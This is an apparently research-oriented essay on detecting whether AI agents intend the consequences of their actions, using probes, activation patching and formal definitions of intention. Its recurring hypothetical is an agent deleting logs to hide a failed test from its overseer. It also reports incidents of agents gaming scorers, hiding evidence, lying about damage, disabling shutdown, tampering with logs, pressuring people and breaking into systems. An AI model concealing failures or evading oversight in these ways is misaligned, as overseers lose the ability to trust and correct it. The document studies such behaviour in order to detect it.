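# Finding where AI agents represent the predicted consequences of long, multi-step actions

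## The test and the problem that long tasks pose for it

A consequence-intervention test is an experiment to find out whether an AI system acted in order to bring about a particular outcome. The experimenter locates the system's internal prediction of that outcome, changes it, and observes whether the action changes. The method comes from interpretability, the study of what neural networks compute and how this produces their behaviour. Its main use would be in AI safety, where people often know what a system did but disagree about why.

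Suppose an engineer asks an AI agent to free disk space on a nearly full server. The agent lists the largest directories, writes a clean-up script and tests it. The test fails, and the server records the failure in a log file that already takes up six gigabytes. The agent fixes the script, clears some old caches, and then deletes the log. The disk now has room, but the overseer, who reads the logs every morning, will never learn that the test failed.

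The agent may have deleted the log because it was large, to keep the overseer from seeing the failure, or for both reasons. The command and its effect on the disk are the same in every case. If the agent only wanted space, the concealment was a side effect, meaning that the agent caused it, perhaps knowingly, but did not act for that reason. If the agent wanted to hide the failure, the concealment was an intended outcome. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) roughly defines an outcome as intended when some other action would be just as good for the agent if it were certain to produce that outcome.

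To run the test, the experimenter first finds where the agent's network represents the prediction that the overseer will not see the failure if the log is deleted. The experimenter then changes that prediction, so that the network computes as if the overseer will see the failure whether or not the log is deleted, and leaves everything else alone, including the expected gain of six gigabytes. If the agent then keeps the log and looks for space elsewhere, the deletion depended on the concealment. If it still deletes the log, the concealment was probably a side effect. The experimenter can also set the expected gain in space to zero and leave the predicted concealment in place. An agent with two reasons, each sufficient on its own, would delete the log under either edit, so the experimenter also has to try both edits together.

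### Why the act does not settle the motive

Real cases are ambiguous in the same way. *Misalignment Bounty* (2025), a crowdsourced collection of agent misbehaviour, describes an agent that was asked to merge log files. The agent gamed the script that scored its work and, just before finishing, removed a file it had created to do this. The write-up treats the removal as hiding evidence, but an agent that was only tidying up would have issued the same command. User reports of agents damaging files are no easier to interpret. Among the reports that record the agent's reaction, *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong in 68%, apologised in 21% and lied in 11%. An agent would carry on if it had not noticed the damage, or if it had noticed and kept quiet.

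The difference affects what a developer does next. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* considers a model that deletes the code monitoring its actions. If the model was confused and trying to make the program faster, a simple filter that holds destructive commands until a user approves them should be enough. A model that meant to escape monitoring would work around the filter, so the developer would need stronger and more expensive protection. The essay also describes ten alarming behaviours for which investigators found harmless explanations. In one, models working on mathematics problems disabled a shutdown mechanism, but stopped doing so once the instructions said that shutdown took priority.

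Investigators do not always agree, even when they have the transcripts. One analysis in *Why did my model do that?* attributed the deliberate underperformance of two models, R1 and o3, almost entirely to confusion about what the user wanted. A reply rejected this explanation for o3 and pointed to experiments on whether the model responds to the consequences of scoring well. Such disputes have no known correct answer to check against, so *Model Incrimination*, a study of suspicious behaviour in six agent tasks, relies on agreement between independent experiments. Demand for explanations has nevertheless grown. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, lists 44 cases of agents acting against their users' intentions in *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, 25 of them with elements of both overreach and deception. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in July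 2026, METR called for investigations into the "motives" behind such acts and how training produced them, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. A working consequence-intervention test would give those investigations a kind of evidence that transcripts lack.

### What there is to read and edit inside an agent

An agent is an AI system that acts repeatedly in an environment and sees the results. Most current agents are built around a language model. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes such an agent as a model plus a harness, the ordinary code that assembles the model's prompts, runs the tools it calls and feeds the results back to it. A step is one round of reasoning, acting and receiving an observation, and a trajectory is the sequence of steps in one task. In the disk-space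 task, listing the directories is one step and deleting the log is another, and the trajectory runs from the engineer's request to the agent's last message.

The model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the network computes long lists of numbers, called activations, in a series of layers. Each layer computes a result from the token's running list and the lists for earlier tokens, then adds that result to the token's running list. A command to delete a file takes several tokens, so the model computes many sets of activations even for this short action.

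A feature is a direction in the activations, or sometimes a single unit, that tends to be active when a particular concept is present. Researchers mostly work with directions because single units often respond to several unrelated concepts. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) also require that strengthening or suppressing a feature change the behaviour connected with its concept. They caution that a direction that meets this requirement may still be only one of several places where the network represents the concept.

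A probe is a small classifier that predicts a given piece of information from a model's activations. To build one for the log example, a researcher would record activations from many runs, label each run by whether the overseer would actually see the failure, and train the classifier to predict the label from the activations. If it also predicts the label accurately on new runs, the activations contain that information.

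An activation edit is any deliberate change to activations during a run, and there are three common kinds:

- Steering adds a chosen direction $v$ to the activations $h$, giving $h + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength; a common way to get $v$ is to average the activations over examples that have some property and subtract the average over examples that lack it.
- Ablation removes a direction $w$ by subtracting whatever part of the activations lies along it, which leaves $h - \frac{h \cdot w}{\|w\|^2}\,w$.
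- Patching overwrites activations in one run with the activations from the same place in another run.

Patching suits the log example because the experimenter can write the second run as needed. Suppose the engineer's request in that run mentions that the server copies every log to the overseer's machine, and the agent leaves the log alone in 90% of such runs, compared with 10% of the original ones. The experimenter copies a chosen set of activations from the second version into the first, and the agent now leaves the log alone 70% of the time. By the measure van Duijn and colleagues give, the patch has recovered (0.7 − 0.1) / (0.9 − 0.1), or three quarters, of the difference between the two versions. A value near 1 would mean that those activations are enough to produce nearly all of the difference.

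### Information that is present but unused

Even if a probe can read "the overseer will not see this" from the agent's activations just before the deletion, that does not prove the prediction motivated the deletion, because a network can encode information that does not affect its output. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) describes a small network that takes three numbers, *i*, *j* and *k*, and computes three intermediate values: *i* + *j*, *i* + *j* + *k*, and *k*. The output step multiplies the first and third by zero and passes on the second. A probe can read *i* + *j* perfectly from the first value, but replacing that value with any other number would not change the output.

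In trained networks too, a probe's accuracy can be a poor guide to which activations affect the output. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined image networks that count objects. In the final layer, probes read the count accurately from the activations at the objects' positions, but patching those activations no longer affected the answer. In the middle layers, patching changed the answer even though probes recovered little about the count. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) studied a language model answering true-or-false questions and ranked the same features by how much a probe relied on them and by how strongly the answer responded to small changes in them. Many of the features that the probe relied on appeared to be readouts that had little effect on the answer.

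This is the central difficulty in the log example. A capable agent that deletes the log only to free space may still accurately represent that the overseer will now miss the failed test. For this agent, the missed test is a foreseen side effect, a consequence it predicted but that played no part in its choice. The probe would give the same reading for this agent as for one that wanted to hide the failure, so only an edit can distinguish them.

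Edits can mislead too. Barez and colleagues point out that unchanged behaviour after an ablation does not prove that the network ignored the information, since it may have used a second copy stored elsewhere. A change in behaviour is also ambiguous, because one edit can disturb several features at once. Steering an agent away from "nobody will see this" might make it more cautious in general, so that it deletes less of everything. To test for this, the experimenter would want to check that it still clears the old caches.

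### One prediction, many steps

The log story is an easy case for the test because a single command does the damage and both of the predictions at issue concern its immediate result. In a harder case, the task takes two hundred steps. At step 12 the agent shortens how long the server keeps its logs. At step 60 it moves the test output to a directory that the overseer rarely opens, and at step 140 it writes a status report that leaves out the failure. Each action has an ordinary justification, and it takes all three to keep the overseer ignorant.

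Sabotage, data theft and sustained deception tend to involve many steps rather than a single deletion. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* describes an agent that researched the maintainers of an open-source project, created fake online identities and tried to pressure one of the maintainers into approving malicious code. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that agents in the Hugging Face affair tried over several days to trick a scoring system, including by attempting to tamper with logs.

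Such tasks are long in the number of steps they take. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) distinguishes this number, the task's horizon, from how much text a model can attend to at once and from whether information persists between steps or sessions. The three can vary independently. For example, a harness can run an agent for hundreds of steps with a small text window by repeatedly summarising what has happened. What the agent expected at step 12 is then available at step 140 only if a summary preserves it.

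Interpretability has few tools for studying long tasks. Most methods for tracing a computation through a network explain how it produced one token, and Barez and colleagues list behaviour that unfolds over many tokens among the field's unsolved problems. *From Actions to Understanding* (2026) similarly argues that methods designed for isolated prompts or single steps miss how an agent's internal state changes over a task and cannot identify when it starts to go wrong. Decoding an agent's later moves in advance also seems hard. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), the best probe recovered a navigating agent's next move 66% of the time, but its next seven moves only about 4% of the time. The theory is incomplete too, since Ward and colleagues define intention for a single decision and leave sequences of decisions to future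 work.

The open problem is that the test assumes a single variable that an experimenter can find and set, and a long task may not contain one. The prediction that the overseer will stay ignorant may be spread across many features, tokens and steps, so an edit in one place leaves the rest intact. It may be stored outside the network, in a note that the agent saves to a file at step 12 and reopens at step 140. The network may recompute it at every step from the text in its context, which undoes any edit made at the previous step. There may also be no prediction at all, if training has left the agent with a habit of deleting logs that contain errors. In each case, the agent would probably delete the log despite the edit, as would an agent that only wanted the disk space.

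## How changing an outcome reveals whether it was intended

Ward and colleagues define an outcome as intended if guaranteeing it under another action would make that action just as good for the agent. This definition applies to people as well as networks. In one of their examples, Bob sets fire to his garage for the insurance money, knowing the fire will destroy Alice's car. He would still light the fire if the car were going to burn anyway, but he would have no reason to if the insurer were going to pay anyway. Bob therefore intended the payment, and the loss of the car was a side effect.

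Lawyers call this direct intent. They also recognise indirect intent, which covers the almost certain side effects of what someone wanted. For example, a person who bombs an aircraft to collect the insurance on it indirectly intends the passengers' deaths. By that wider standard, an agent that deletes a log to free space, knowing that the overseer will then miss a failure, may well be at fault. The consequence-intervention test does not measure this kind of fault.

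### The log example in numbers

The definition compares actions, so the agent in the log example needs an alternative to deletion. Suppose it could also compress the log, which makes the file smaller but leaves it readable. Clearing the old caches has already freed four gigabytes. Deleting the six-gigabyte log would bring the total to ten, while compressing it would bring it to six, which is enough for the engineer.

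Suppose one agent wants to conceal the failed test. Its utility, the number that measures how good a result is for the agent, is $S + 3H$, where $S$ is 1 if the disk has enough free space and 0 otherwise, and $H$ is 1 if the failure stays hidden and 0 otherwise. A second agent only wants to free disk space, so its utility is the number of gigabytes freed.

| | Delete the log | Compress the log |
|---|---|---|
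| **Concealing agent** | 4 | 1 |
| with concealment guaranteed | 4 | 4 |
| with enough space guaranteed | 4 | 1 |
| **Tidy agent** | 10 | 6 |
| with concealment guaranteed | 10 | 6 |
| with ten gigabytes guaranteed | 10 | 10 |

Without intervention, both agents delete the log. Guaranteeing concealment raises compression to 4 for the first agent, equal to deletion, so this agent intended the concealment. Guaranteeing enough space makes no difference to it, because compression already frees enough. The tidy agent instead intended to free the space. It would delete the log whether or not the failure stayed hidden, but would have no reason to if compression also freed ten gigabytes.

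### Alternatives, minimal sets and situations

The full definition extends this comparison to uncertain results and to agents with several reasons. It uses a causal model, a set of equations for how the agent's decision affects outcomes and how the outcomes affect its utility. A policy is a rule that selects an action for whatever the agent observes. If the agent follows policy $\pi$, it intended a set of outcomes $Y$ when some alternative policy $\hat{\pi}$ satisfies

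$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum U\Big] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{\hat{\pi}}\Big[\sum U_{Y_{\pi|W}}\Big]$$

and no smaller set would do. The left side is the expected total utility of the policy that the agent follows. The right side is the expected total utility of the alternative, in a modified world where the outcomes in $Y$ turn out as they would have under $\pi$. $W$ lists the situations in which this modification applies. For the concealing agent, with $Y$ containing only $H$, the inequality reads 4 ≤ 4.

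The alternative must come from a set of reference policies, and the choice of this set can change the verdict. Suppose the alternative is to leave the log alone. The four gigabytes from the caches are too little, so this option's score is 0 for the concealing agent. The score rises to 1 if the agent is guaranteed enough space, to 3 if it is guaranteed concealment, and to 4 only if it is guaranteed both. The agent now counts as having intended both outcomes. This doesn't contradict the result for compression, because that comparison concerns why the agent deleted the log rather than shrinking it, while the comparison with inaction concerns why it touched the log at all.

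*Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018), on which Ward and colleagues build, introduced reference sets. It describes a man who chooses between two jobs that each pay $1,000. One would impress his girlfriend and the other would please his parents. He takes the first. Compared with having no job, he intends both to earn the money and to impress her, but compared with the other job, he intends only to impress her.

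Minimality, the requirement that no smaller set would do, excludes side effects from the intended outcomes. Suppose deleting the log also shortens the nightly backup, which doesn't matter to the agent. If space, concealment and a shorter backup were all guaranteed, leaving the log alone would be as good as deleting it. But the same would be true if only space and concealment were guaranteed, so the shorter backup doesn't count as intended.

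The minimality condition can also exclude an outcome that the agent wanted. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a student who values good grades at 10, a job at 10 and studying at −1, and who must study to get the grades that lead to the job. Guaranteeing the grades also secures the job, so the smallest sufficient set contains only the grades, and the definition implies that the student did not intend to get the job. They can restore the expected verdict by adding a separate variable for the student's sense of accomplishment. Ward and colleagues keep the minimality condition, so their definition has the same problem. If an agent wants to hide a failure for its own sake, and also wants to save the project that the failure would end, their definition would imply that the agent did not intend to save the project.

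The list of situations, $W$, must also be minimal. If the overseer is on leave in some weeks and nobody else reads the logs, the failure would stay hidden in those weeks whatever the agent did. The agent intends the concealment only in the weeks when deletion determines whether the failure stays hidden.

This last condition fixes a problem in Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's older definition, under which an agent intends a result if it acts in order to affect the relevant variable and the result is the best one it considers possible. Ward and colleagues apply this definition to a recommendation algorithm that shows addictive videos to increase viewing time. Occasionally a user falls asleep with the app running, which is the best result for the algorithm but beyond its control. Under the older definition, the algorithm intends people to watch only in the cases where they fall asleep. Under the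 newer one, it intends them to watch when its choice of video keeps them watching, and never intends them to fall asleep. Ward and colleagues also prove that, under their definition, an agent can only intend outcomes that its decision causes according to its own model of the world.

### Reading intention from behaviour

Investigators rarely know an agent's utility or beliefs, so Ward and colleagues also define intention using behaviour alone. They model the agent as a function from a change in the environment to the policy the agent would adopt there. The agent behaviourally intended an outcome if fixing that outcome, again with the smallest sufficient set, changes its policy.

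The two definitions provably agree under two conditions. The agent must be robustly optimal, meaning that after any change to the environment it adopts a policy with the highest available expected utility. It must also give up its original policy once an alternative becomes equally good. The log example depends on the second condition because the guarantee only makes compression as good as deletion, so an indifferent agent might go on deleting. The first condition is much harder to satisfy. An agent that wants to hide the failure but misunderstands the guarantee would keep deleting, and the test would wrongly indicate that it didn't intend to hide the failure.

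The behavioural definition worked fairly well on CoinRun, a video game where a character runs through a level to collect a coin. One agent had trained on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When experimenters placed the coin directly in front of the agent, it still ran to the end of the level, so getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for its policy. An agent trained with coins in many positions did change course. Ward and colleagues say they could not check every combination of outcomes even in this game, and the number of combinations grows quickly in longer tasks.

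They also tried the definition on GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, in a few short conversations. A user who seemed to be having a heart attack asked whether to chew aspirin, and the model said to call for emergency help. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, the model recommended the aspirin. By the behavioural definition, it had intended the user to get help. In another conversation, the model had instructions to make the user say "banana". It stopped hinting once the user had said the word, but kept hinting when the user said "apple" instead. When its instructions stated that the user would only say "banana" after saying "monkey", it tried to get the user to say "monkey" first and then moved on, so the test also identified saying "monkey" as an intended means.

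In the last conversation, the user asked GPT-4 to translate a French text that contained instructions for making the explosive C-4 into English, and it did. When the user added that they already knew how to make C-4, GPT-4 refused. Taken literally, the definition implies that the model had intended to teach the user to make explosives, because it stopped translating once the user had that knowledge. Ward and colleagues offer two other readings, and in both the experiment changed more than the outcome. The model may not have recognised what the text described until the user named it, so the added sentence changed its understanding. Or it may have known all along, and the word "C-4" changed its goals by making it give more weight to avoiding harm.

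Added text can change an action without describing an outcome. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) interrupted a model's reasoning in a grid task and inserted a sentence asserting that the model's second-choice move was correct. The model always switched to that move when it had given less than 0.7 probability to the move it made without the insertion, and it switched in 62.5% of cases even when that probability was at least 0.95. An agent told that the overseer will never see the log might likewise change its behaviour because of the text's suggestion rather than the outcome described. The study used a neutral sentence and a supportive one for comparison, and a test of intention needs similar controls.

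Other papers have nevertheless used this definition. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) uses it in benchmarks that test whether models have consistent intentions, and *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) uses it so that misleading someone by accident does not count as deception.

### An older version of the test in animal learning

Psychologists faced the same problem with rats, which they could not tell about a change in outcome. Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and gave them another kind regardless of what they did. They then gave some rats an aversion to the food earned by pressing and the others an aversion to the free food. When the lever was available again but produced no food, the rats with an aversion to the earned food pressed less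 than the others.

Because no food arrived during the test, the rats could not learn then that pressing now led to something unpleasant. They must have combined what they already knew about the lever with the food's new value. The comparison group shows that acquiring an aversion does not reduce pressing in general, and later checks confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong. An activation edit needs the same precautions, namely a comparison edit to an irrelevant prediction and evidence that the main edit changed what the agent expects.

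Devaluation changes how much the animal wants the outcome but leaves the connection between action and outcome intact. Another procedure, contingency degradation, is closer to the guarantee in Ward and colleagues' definition. *Translational studies of goal-directed action as a framework for classifying deficits* (Griffiths, Morris and Balleine, 2014) describes an experiment in which rats could press a lever for one food and pull a chain for another. When the experimenters made one of the foods equally likely whether or not the rats worked for it, the rats did less of the action that had earned it and kept doing the other.

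Neither procedure affects a habit. *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* (Bouton, 2021) reviews experiments in which rats with enough training kept pressing a lever for food that they would have refused to eat. Predictable rewards encouraged this. Rats that earned food every time a tone sounded formed a habit, while rats that earned food only half the times it sounded still responded to devaluation. If training can produce something like a habit in an AI agent, it would likely appear in a consistently rewarded routine, such as deleting logs that contain errors.

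However, behaviour that doesn't change may still be goal-directed, because the experimenter may have manipulated the wrong thing, as Heyes and Dickinson (1995) point out in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*. For example, making a hungry rat thirsty changes how hard it works for sugar solution only if it has previously had the chance to consume both the solution and food pellets while thirsty. *The evaluation of devaluation* (Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2026) also warns that weak devaluation makes goal-directed actions look like habits.

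Testing different steps in a sequence of actions can give different answers, even when the steps lead to the same outcome. In *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005) trained thirsty rats to perform two actions in order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, for sugar solution. After an injection that paired the solution with illness, the rats performed the second action less but the first as often as before. They performed the first action less only if they had tasted the solution again between the illness and the test. Language models may not work the same way.

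### From the outcome to the agent's prediction of it

A change in the world affects an agent's choice only if the agent notices and understands it. If the overseer stopped reading the logs a month ago without the agent knowing, the failure is guaranteed to stay hidden whatever the agent does, but an agent that wants to hide it will still delete the log. Telling the agent about the overseer could change its behaviour for other reasons, as in the C-4 conversation. Editing the agent's prediction changes the belief directly, which avoids both problems. It is also closer to the original definition, which is about the agent's own model of the world.

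The experimenter has to find the prediction, though, and may need to find more than one. To guarantee concealment, the edit must make the agent expect that the failure will stay hidden even if it compresses the log, and an agent that never considered compression may have no such expectation to edit. The experimenter could instead remove the expected concealment from deletion. *Identifying Intended Effects with Causal Models* (Compagno, 2024) proposes this kind of test for people. To find out whether athletes train to win medals, an experimenter could bar some of them from competitions and see whether they train less. With concealment removed, deletion falls to 1 for the concealing agent, the same as compression, and the conclusion is the same as before.

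Removing an outcome and guaranteeing it can give different results about whether it was intended. Suppose an agent values each freed gigabyte at 1, but only if a failure stays hidden. Deleting the log frees ten gigabytes and hides the failure, so it is worth 10 to the agent. Compression frees six gigabytes but doesn't hide the failure, so it is worth 0. If an experimenter guarantees only concealment, compression becomes worth 6, so the agent still deletes the log and appears not to have intended the concealment. If the experimenter removes concealment instead, both options are worth 0 and the agent no longer has a reason to delete. The full definition classifies the concealment as intended, because guaranteeing both concealment and ten freed gigabytes makes compression worth 10, the same as deletion.

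The edit must also leave the agent's goals unchanged, or the result will be ambiguous in the same way as the C-4 conversation. The agent's other expectations must change to match the edit. In a causal model, fixing one outcome automatically updates everything that depends on it, but this may not happen in a network. After an edit, the agent might predict that the overseer will see the failure and still predict praise for a flawless run. Robust optimality is also still an assumption, because the agent has to choose sensibly based on a belief the experimenter inserted.

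The restriction to a single decision also limits the formalism for long tasks. Ward and colleagues fit longer behaviour into it by treating the choice of a whole policy as that decision. The shortened log retention at step 12, the moved test output at step 60 and the incomplete report at step 140 then belong to one policy, which an investigator can compare with another that keeps the overseer informed. The comparison may show that the agent intended the concealment, but it does not identify the steps at which the agent had to predict it. A language model also computes each action as it reaches that step, rather than settling on a policy at the start, and an activation edit can only change what the model is computing at that step.

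### Does the answer depend on the observer?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goals objectively, because the result depends on the observer's model of the agent. One of their arguments is that the same behavior fits goals described at different levels of detail. For example, a mouse that runs through a maze to a piece of cheese might want that piece, any cheese, or an end to its hunger.

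Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that intention depends on the model in this way. They discuss a runaway trolley that will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a loop of track, where it will hit one man and stop. The person who diverts it intended only the collision if the model has separate variables for the collision and the man's death, but intended the death if a single variable covers both.

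The objection is correct that an investigator must choose which outcomes and alternatives to consider, as the two verdicts on the freed space showed. But once these are chosen, whether the agent stops deleting the log is a matter of fact. Further edits can often settle more detailed questions, such as whether the agent is hiding the failure from this overseer or from everyone. To test this, an experimenter could make the agent predict that a colleague will see the failure but the overseer will not. Rajcic and Søgaard mainly ask that researchers state their assumptions and keep to suitable settings, and do not reject such measurements outright.

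They also trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights (the fixed numbers that training produces) which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. This is evidence against a universal detector that reads goals from the weights of unfamiliar networks. It is weaker evidence against a consequence-intervention test, which looks for a prediction in one network's activations and does not require other networks to encode it in the same way.

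Their argument about what an agent represents is harder to answer. A mouse may learn to look for something yellow and so find cheese without representing cheese. In the same way, an agent might delete the log because it predicts a report with no errors, without representing that the overseer will be misled. An edit could show that the deletion depended on this prediction, but not whether the agent intended to deceive, because that depends on how we describe its goal.

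## What counts as a predicted consequence, and whether an agent must have one

To edit the prediction that the overseer will not see the failure, an experimenter first has to be sure of having found a prediction. Researchers have found features for concealment in deployed models, but that label could fit a feature that tracks any of five things:

- the concept of concealment, wherever it comes up;
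- an act of concealment that the agent has already written;
- an act of concealment that the agent is going to commit;
- the overseer's ignorance after a given action;
- how good or bad that ignorance would be for the agent.

Of the five, only the overseer's ignorance after a given action is a predicted consequence. All five tend to occur together in the original log runs, so a probe trained on those runs could detect any of them. The experimenter needs cases where some occur without the others.

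### Telling the five apart

The concept of hiding something is the easiest to separate. A feature for this concept will be active when the agent summarises a news story about a company that hid its losses, although the agent is hiding nothing. It may also be active when the engineer's request says "never hide a failed test", and an investigator could then wrongly conclude that the agent plans to hide one.

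When the agent has already written a deletion command to conceal something, the experimenter can measure the feature's activation just before and just after the command. A feature that becomes active only afterwards represents what the agent has done and cannot have helped cause it.

Separating what the agent will do from what will follow requires changing the command's effect. If the agent knows that the server copies every log to the overseer's machine, it knows that deleting the log hides nothing. If it deletes the log anyway, a feature that predicts the deletion will stay active, but a feature for the overseer's ignorance should not. It is also useful to test a different act with the same result. For example, the agent might move the log to a directory that the overseer cannot open.

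An experimenter can distinguish a feature for the overseer's ignorance from a feature for value by giving the agent instructions that reward clean reports in some runs and instructions that reward reporting failures in others. Deletion hides the failure in both cases, so the ignorance feature's activation should stay the same, while the value feature's should reverse. A feature for overall value would also respond to unrelated good news, such as a faster backup. Editing it would probably change the action whichever outcome had made the action attractive, so the edit could not show that the agent acted to conceal the failure.

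Even a feature that passes all these checks may be of little use if it doesn't distinguish between actions. Suppose the agent is 90% likely to delete the log and otherwise compresses it. It predicts that the failure will stay hidden with probability 0.95 if it deletes the log and 0.05 if it compresses it. The overall probability it gives to the failure staying hidden is then 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05, or 0.86. If an experimenter lowers this single number to 0.05, the network may compute as if it were going to compress the log. The agent then compresses it, and the experimenter wrongly concludes that it had wanted to hide the failure. The experimenter needs a separate value for each action, in order to raise the one for compression or lower the one for deletion.

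One way to read an agent's predictions for alternative commands is to copy the run, write a different command into each copy, and apply the probe before the command executes. But the command is already in the network's context by then, so the probe may detect a prediction that played no part in choosing between the commands.

### Forecasts of the agent's own behaviour

In *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering*, Kortukov, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) looked for information about what a model is going to do. They studied six behaviours in four open-weight models that reason in writing before they answer. Three of the behaviours were multiple-choice preferences for a smaller immediate reward, wealth, and avoiding shutdown. The others were complying with a harmful request, following an instruction planted in the material the model was working on, and siding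 with a user whom most readers had judged to be in the wrong.

They first sampled ten responses to each prompt. Depending on the model and the behaviour, between 23% and 88% of prompts produced the behaviour in some responses but not others, so the outcome was still open when the reasoning began. They then cut each response after every sentence and had the model finish it at least ten more times. They labelled each cut point with the share of continuations that showed the behaviour. Small differences in wording could change this share substantially. In one example, a model complied with a harmful request 70% of the time after a first sentence beginning with "Okay", and 40% of the time after one beginning with "Alright".

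The probes predicted these labels from activations at the end of each sentence. On new prompts, they classified whether the behaviour was more likely than not with 64% to 91% accuracy, exceeding 70% in 20 of the 24 combinations of model and behaviour. Their estimates of the exact probability were rougher, with average errors of 0.2 to 0.3 for the multiple-choice questions and typical errors of 0.1 to 0.2 for the rest.

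Kortukov and colleagues also trained the same kind of probe only on activations from final answers, where the behaviour was already in the text. These probes did about as well as the others on final answers but were much worse at predicting the outcome from earlier sentences, although the gap narrowed in the last third of the reasoning. This is good evidence that a model encodes what it has done differently from what it is about to do. Researchers commonly derive steering directions from finished responses, so a consequence-intervention test that uses such directions may miss the model's representation of what it is about to do.

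The successful probes predict the model's own actions, since every label came from what the model went on to write. For a question about shutdown, the label recorded how often the model chose a particular letter, and the choice had no effect on whether anything was shut down. A probe could score perfectly by detecting a leaning towards answer B, even if the network represented nothing about what B would cause. The paper suggests that these features capture the model's intentions. In the sense relevant to the test, however, an intention needs an outcome beyond the act, and these experiments did not vary one.

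The paper's steering method doesn't settle the question either. It generates ten candidates for the next sentence, scores each with a probe, and keeps the one with the highest or lowest score. Depending on which it kept, one model's rate of short-sighted choices fell from 46% to 5% or rose to 89%. But the method selects text and doesn't change the activations, so it would work whether or not the model itself used the information that the probe reads.

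The same resampling could supply labels for consequences. At each cut, an experimenter would insert either the deletion or the compression, let the run continue on a test server, and record whether the overseer saw the failure. Half of the servers would copy their logs elsewhere, so the command alone would not determine the label. The agent would also need enough information to predict the outcome, since the labels would record what happened.

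### A proof that capable agents must know what their actions do

These methods all assume that there is a prediction to find. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, and that an agent can behave intelligently without predictions by responding to what it observes. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that this approach has limits.

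The theorem concerns an environment with a finite number of states. The agent always sees the current state and can get from any state to any other, and the probability that an action leads from one state to another does not change over time. The agent receives a goal and chooses its actions without randomness. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as reaching the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, or a choice between several such sequences. The number of sub-goals is the goal's depth, $n$. The agent must also be competent, meaning that for every goal up to depth $n$ its chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance, where $\delta$ is its failure rate.

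Here, a world model is a set of estimates of $P(s' \mid s, a)$, the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. Each estimate is a prediction conditional on an action, as the test requires. The proof shows how to recover these estimates by offering the agent bets and observing only its choices.

Suppose a repair command works 70% of the time, which the observer does not know. The observer tells the agent to run the command ten times and to bet, with its first action, on whether it will work more than $r$ times or at most $r$ times. The agent meets its goal if the bet is correct. The probability of more than six successes is 65%, and the probability of more than seven is 38%. An optimal agent therefore bets on "more" when $r$ is 6 and on "at most" when $r$ is 7. From this switch the observer can infer that the command works between about 65% and 74% of the time, without seeing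 it run. With a hundred attempts, the range would be about one percentage point wide.

For agents that are less than optimal, the error in the recovered estimate $\hat{P}$ satisfies

$$\left|\hat{P} - P\right| \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

where $P$ is the true probability. If $P$ is 0.7 and the failure rate is 0.1, the error is at most 0.22 at a depth of 11 and 0.07 at a depth of 101. Depth can also make up for a high failure rate. An agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate, but does so for goals of depth 1,001, must still have an error below 0.07.

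The bound is much weaker for rare events. For an outcome with a probability of one in a thousand, the bound at a depth of 101 and a failure rate of 0.1 allows an error nearly five times that probability. A competent agent might therefore have a poor estimate of how likely a rare consequence is, even a disastrous one.

Richens and colleagues tried the method on agents they trained in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. The recovered models were still accurate on average and improved as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

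The theorem does not apply to purely short-sighted agents. If a goal must be achieved immediately after the next action, the agent only needs to know which action is most likely to achieve it. Suppose an agent wants to hide the failure, and compressing the log would work 10% of the time. It would delete the log instead, whether deletion worked 90% of the time or 20%. Its choice therefore does not reveal the probabilities, and the paper proves that no procedure can recover them from such an agent.

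Later work removed some of the restrictions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the theorem to agents that act partly at random and do not see the whole state, while requiring competence at far fewer goals. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) showed that good average performance is enough. An earlier paper, *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024), concerned changes in the environment rather than new goals. It proved that an agent that copes well with a large enough range of such changes must have learned which variables cause which. The proof covered only decisions that do not affect the environment, such as classifying an image, but *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) extended it to actions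 that do.

Nayebi also points out two limits that matter for the log example. First, no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must make distinctions its tasks never test. If the agent's goals have never depended on what an overseer knows, its competence is no reason to expect it to predict anything about the overseer. Second, to perform well, an agent must know how likely each result is after each action, but not what would have happened on a particular occasion had it acted differently. Before acting, it needs only the probabilities to compare deletion with compression. Ward and colleagues' full definition of intention requires more when results are uncertain, because it evaluates the alternative with the results that the agent's own policy would have produced in the same situation.

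### Having a model and consulting it

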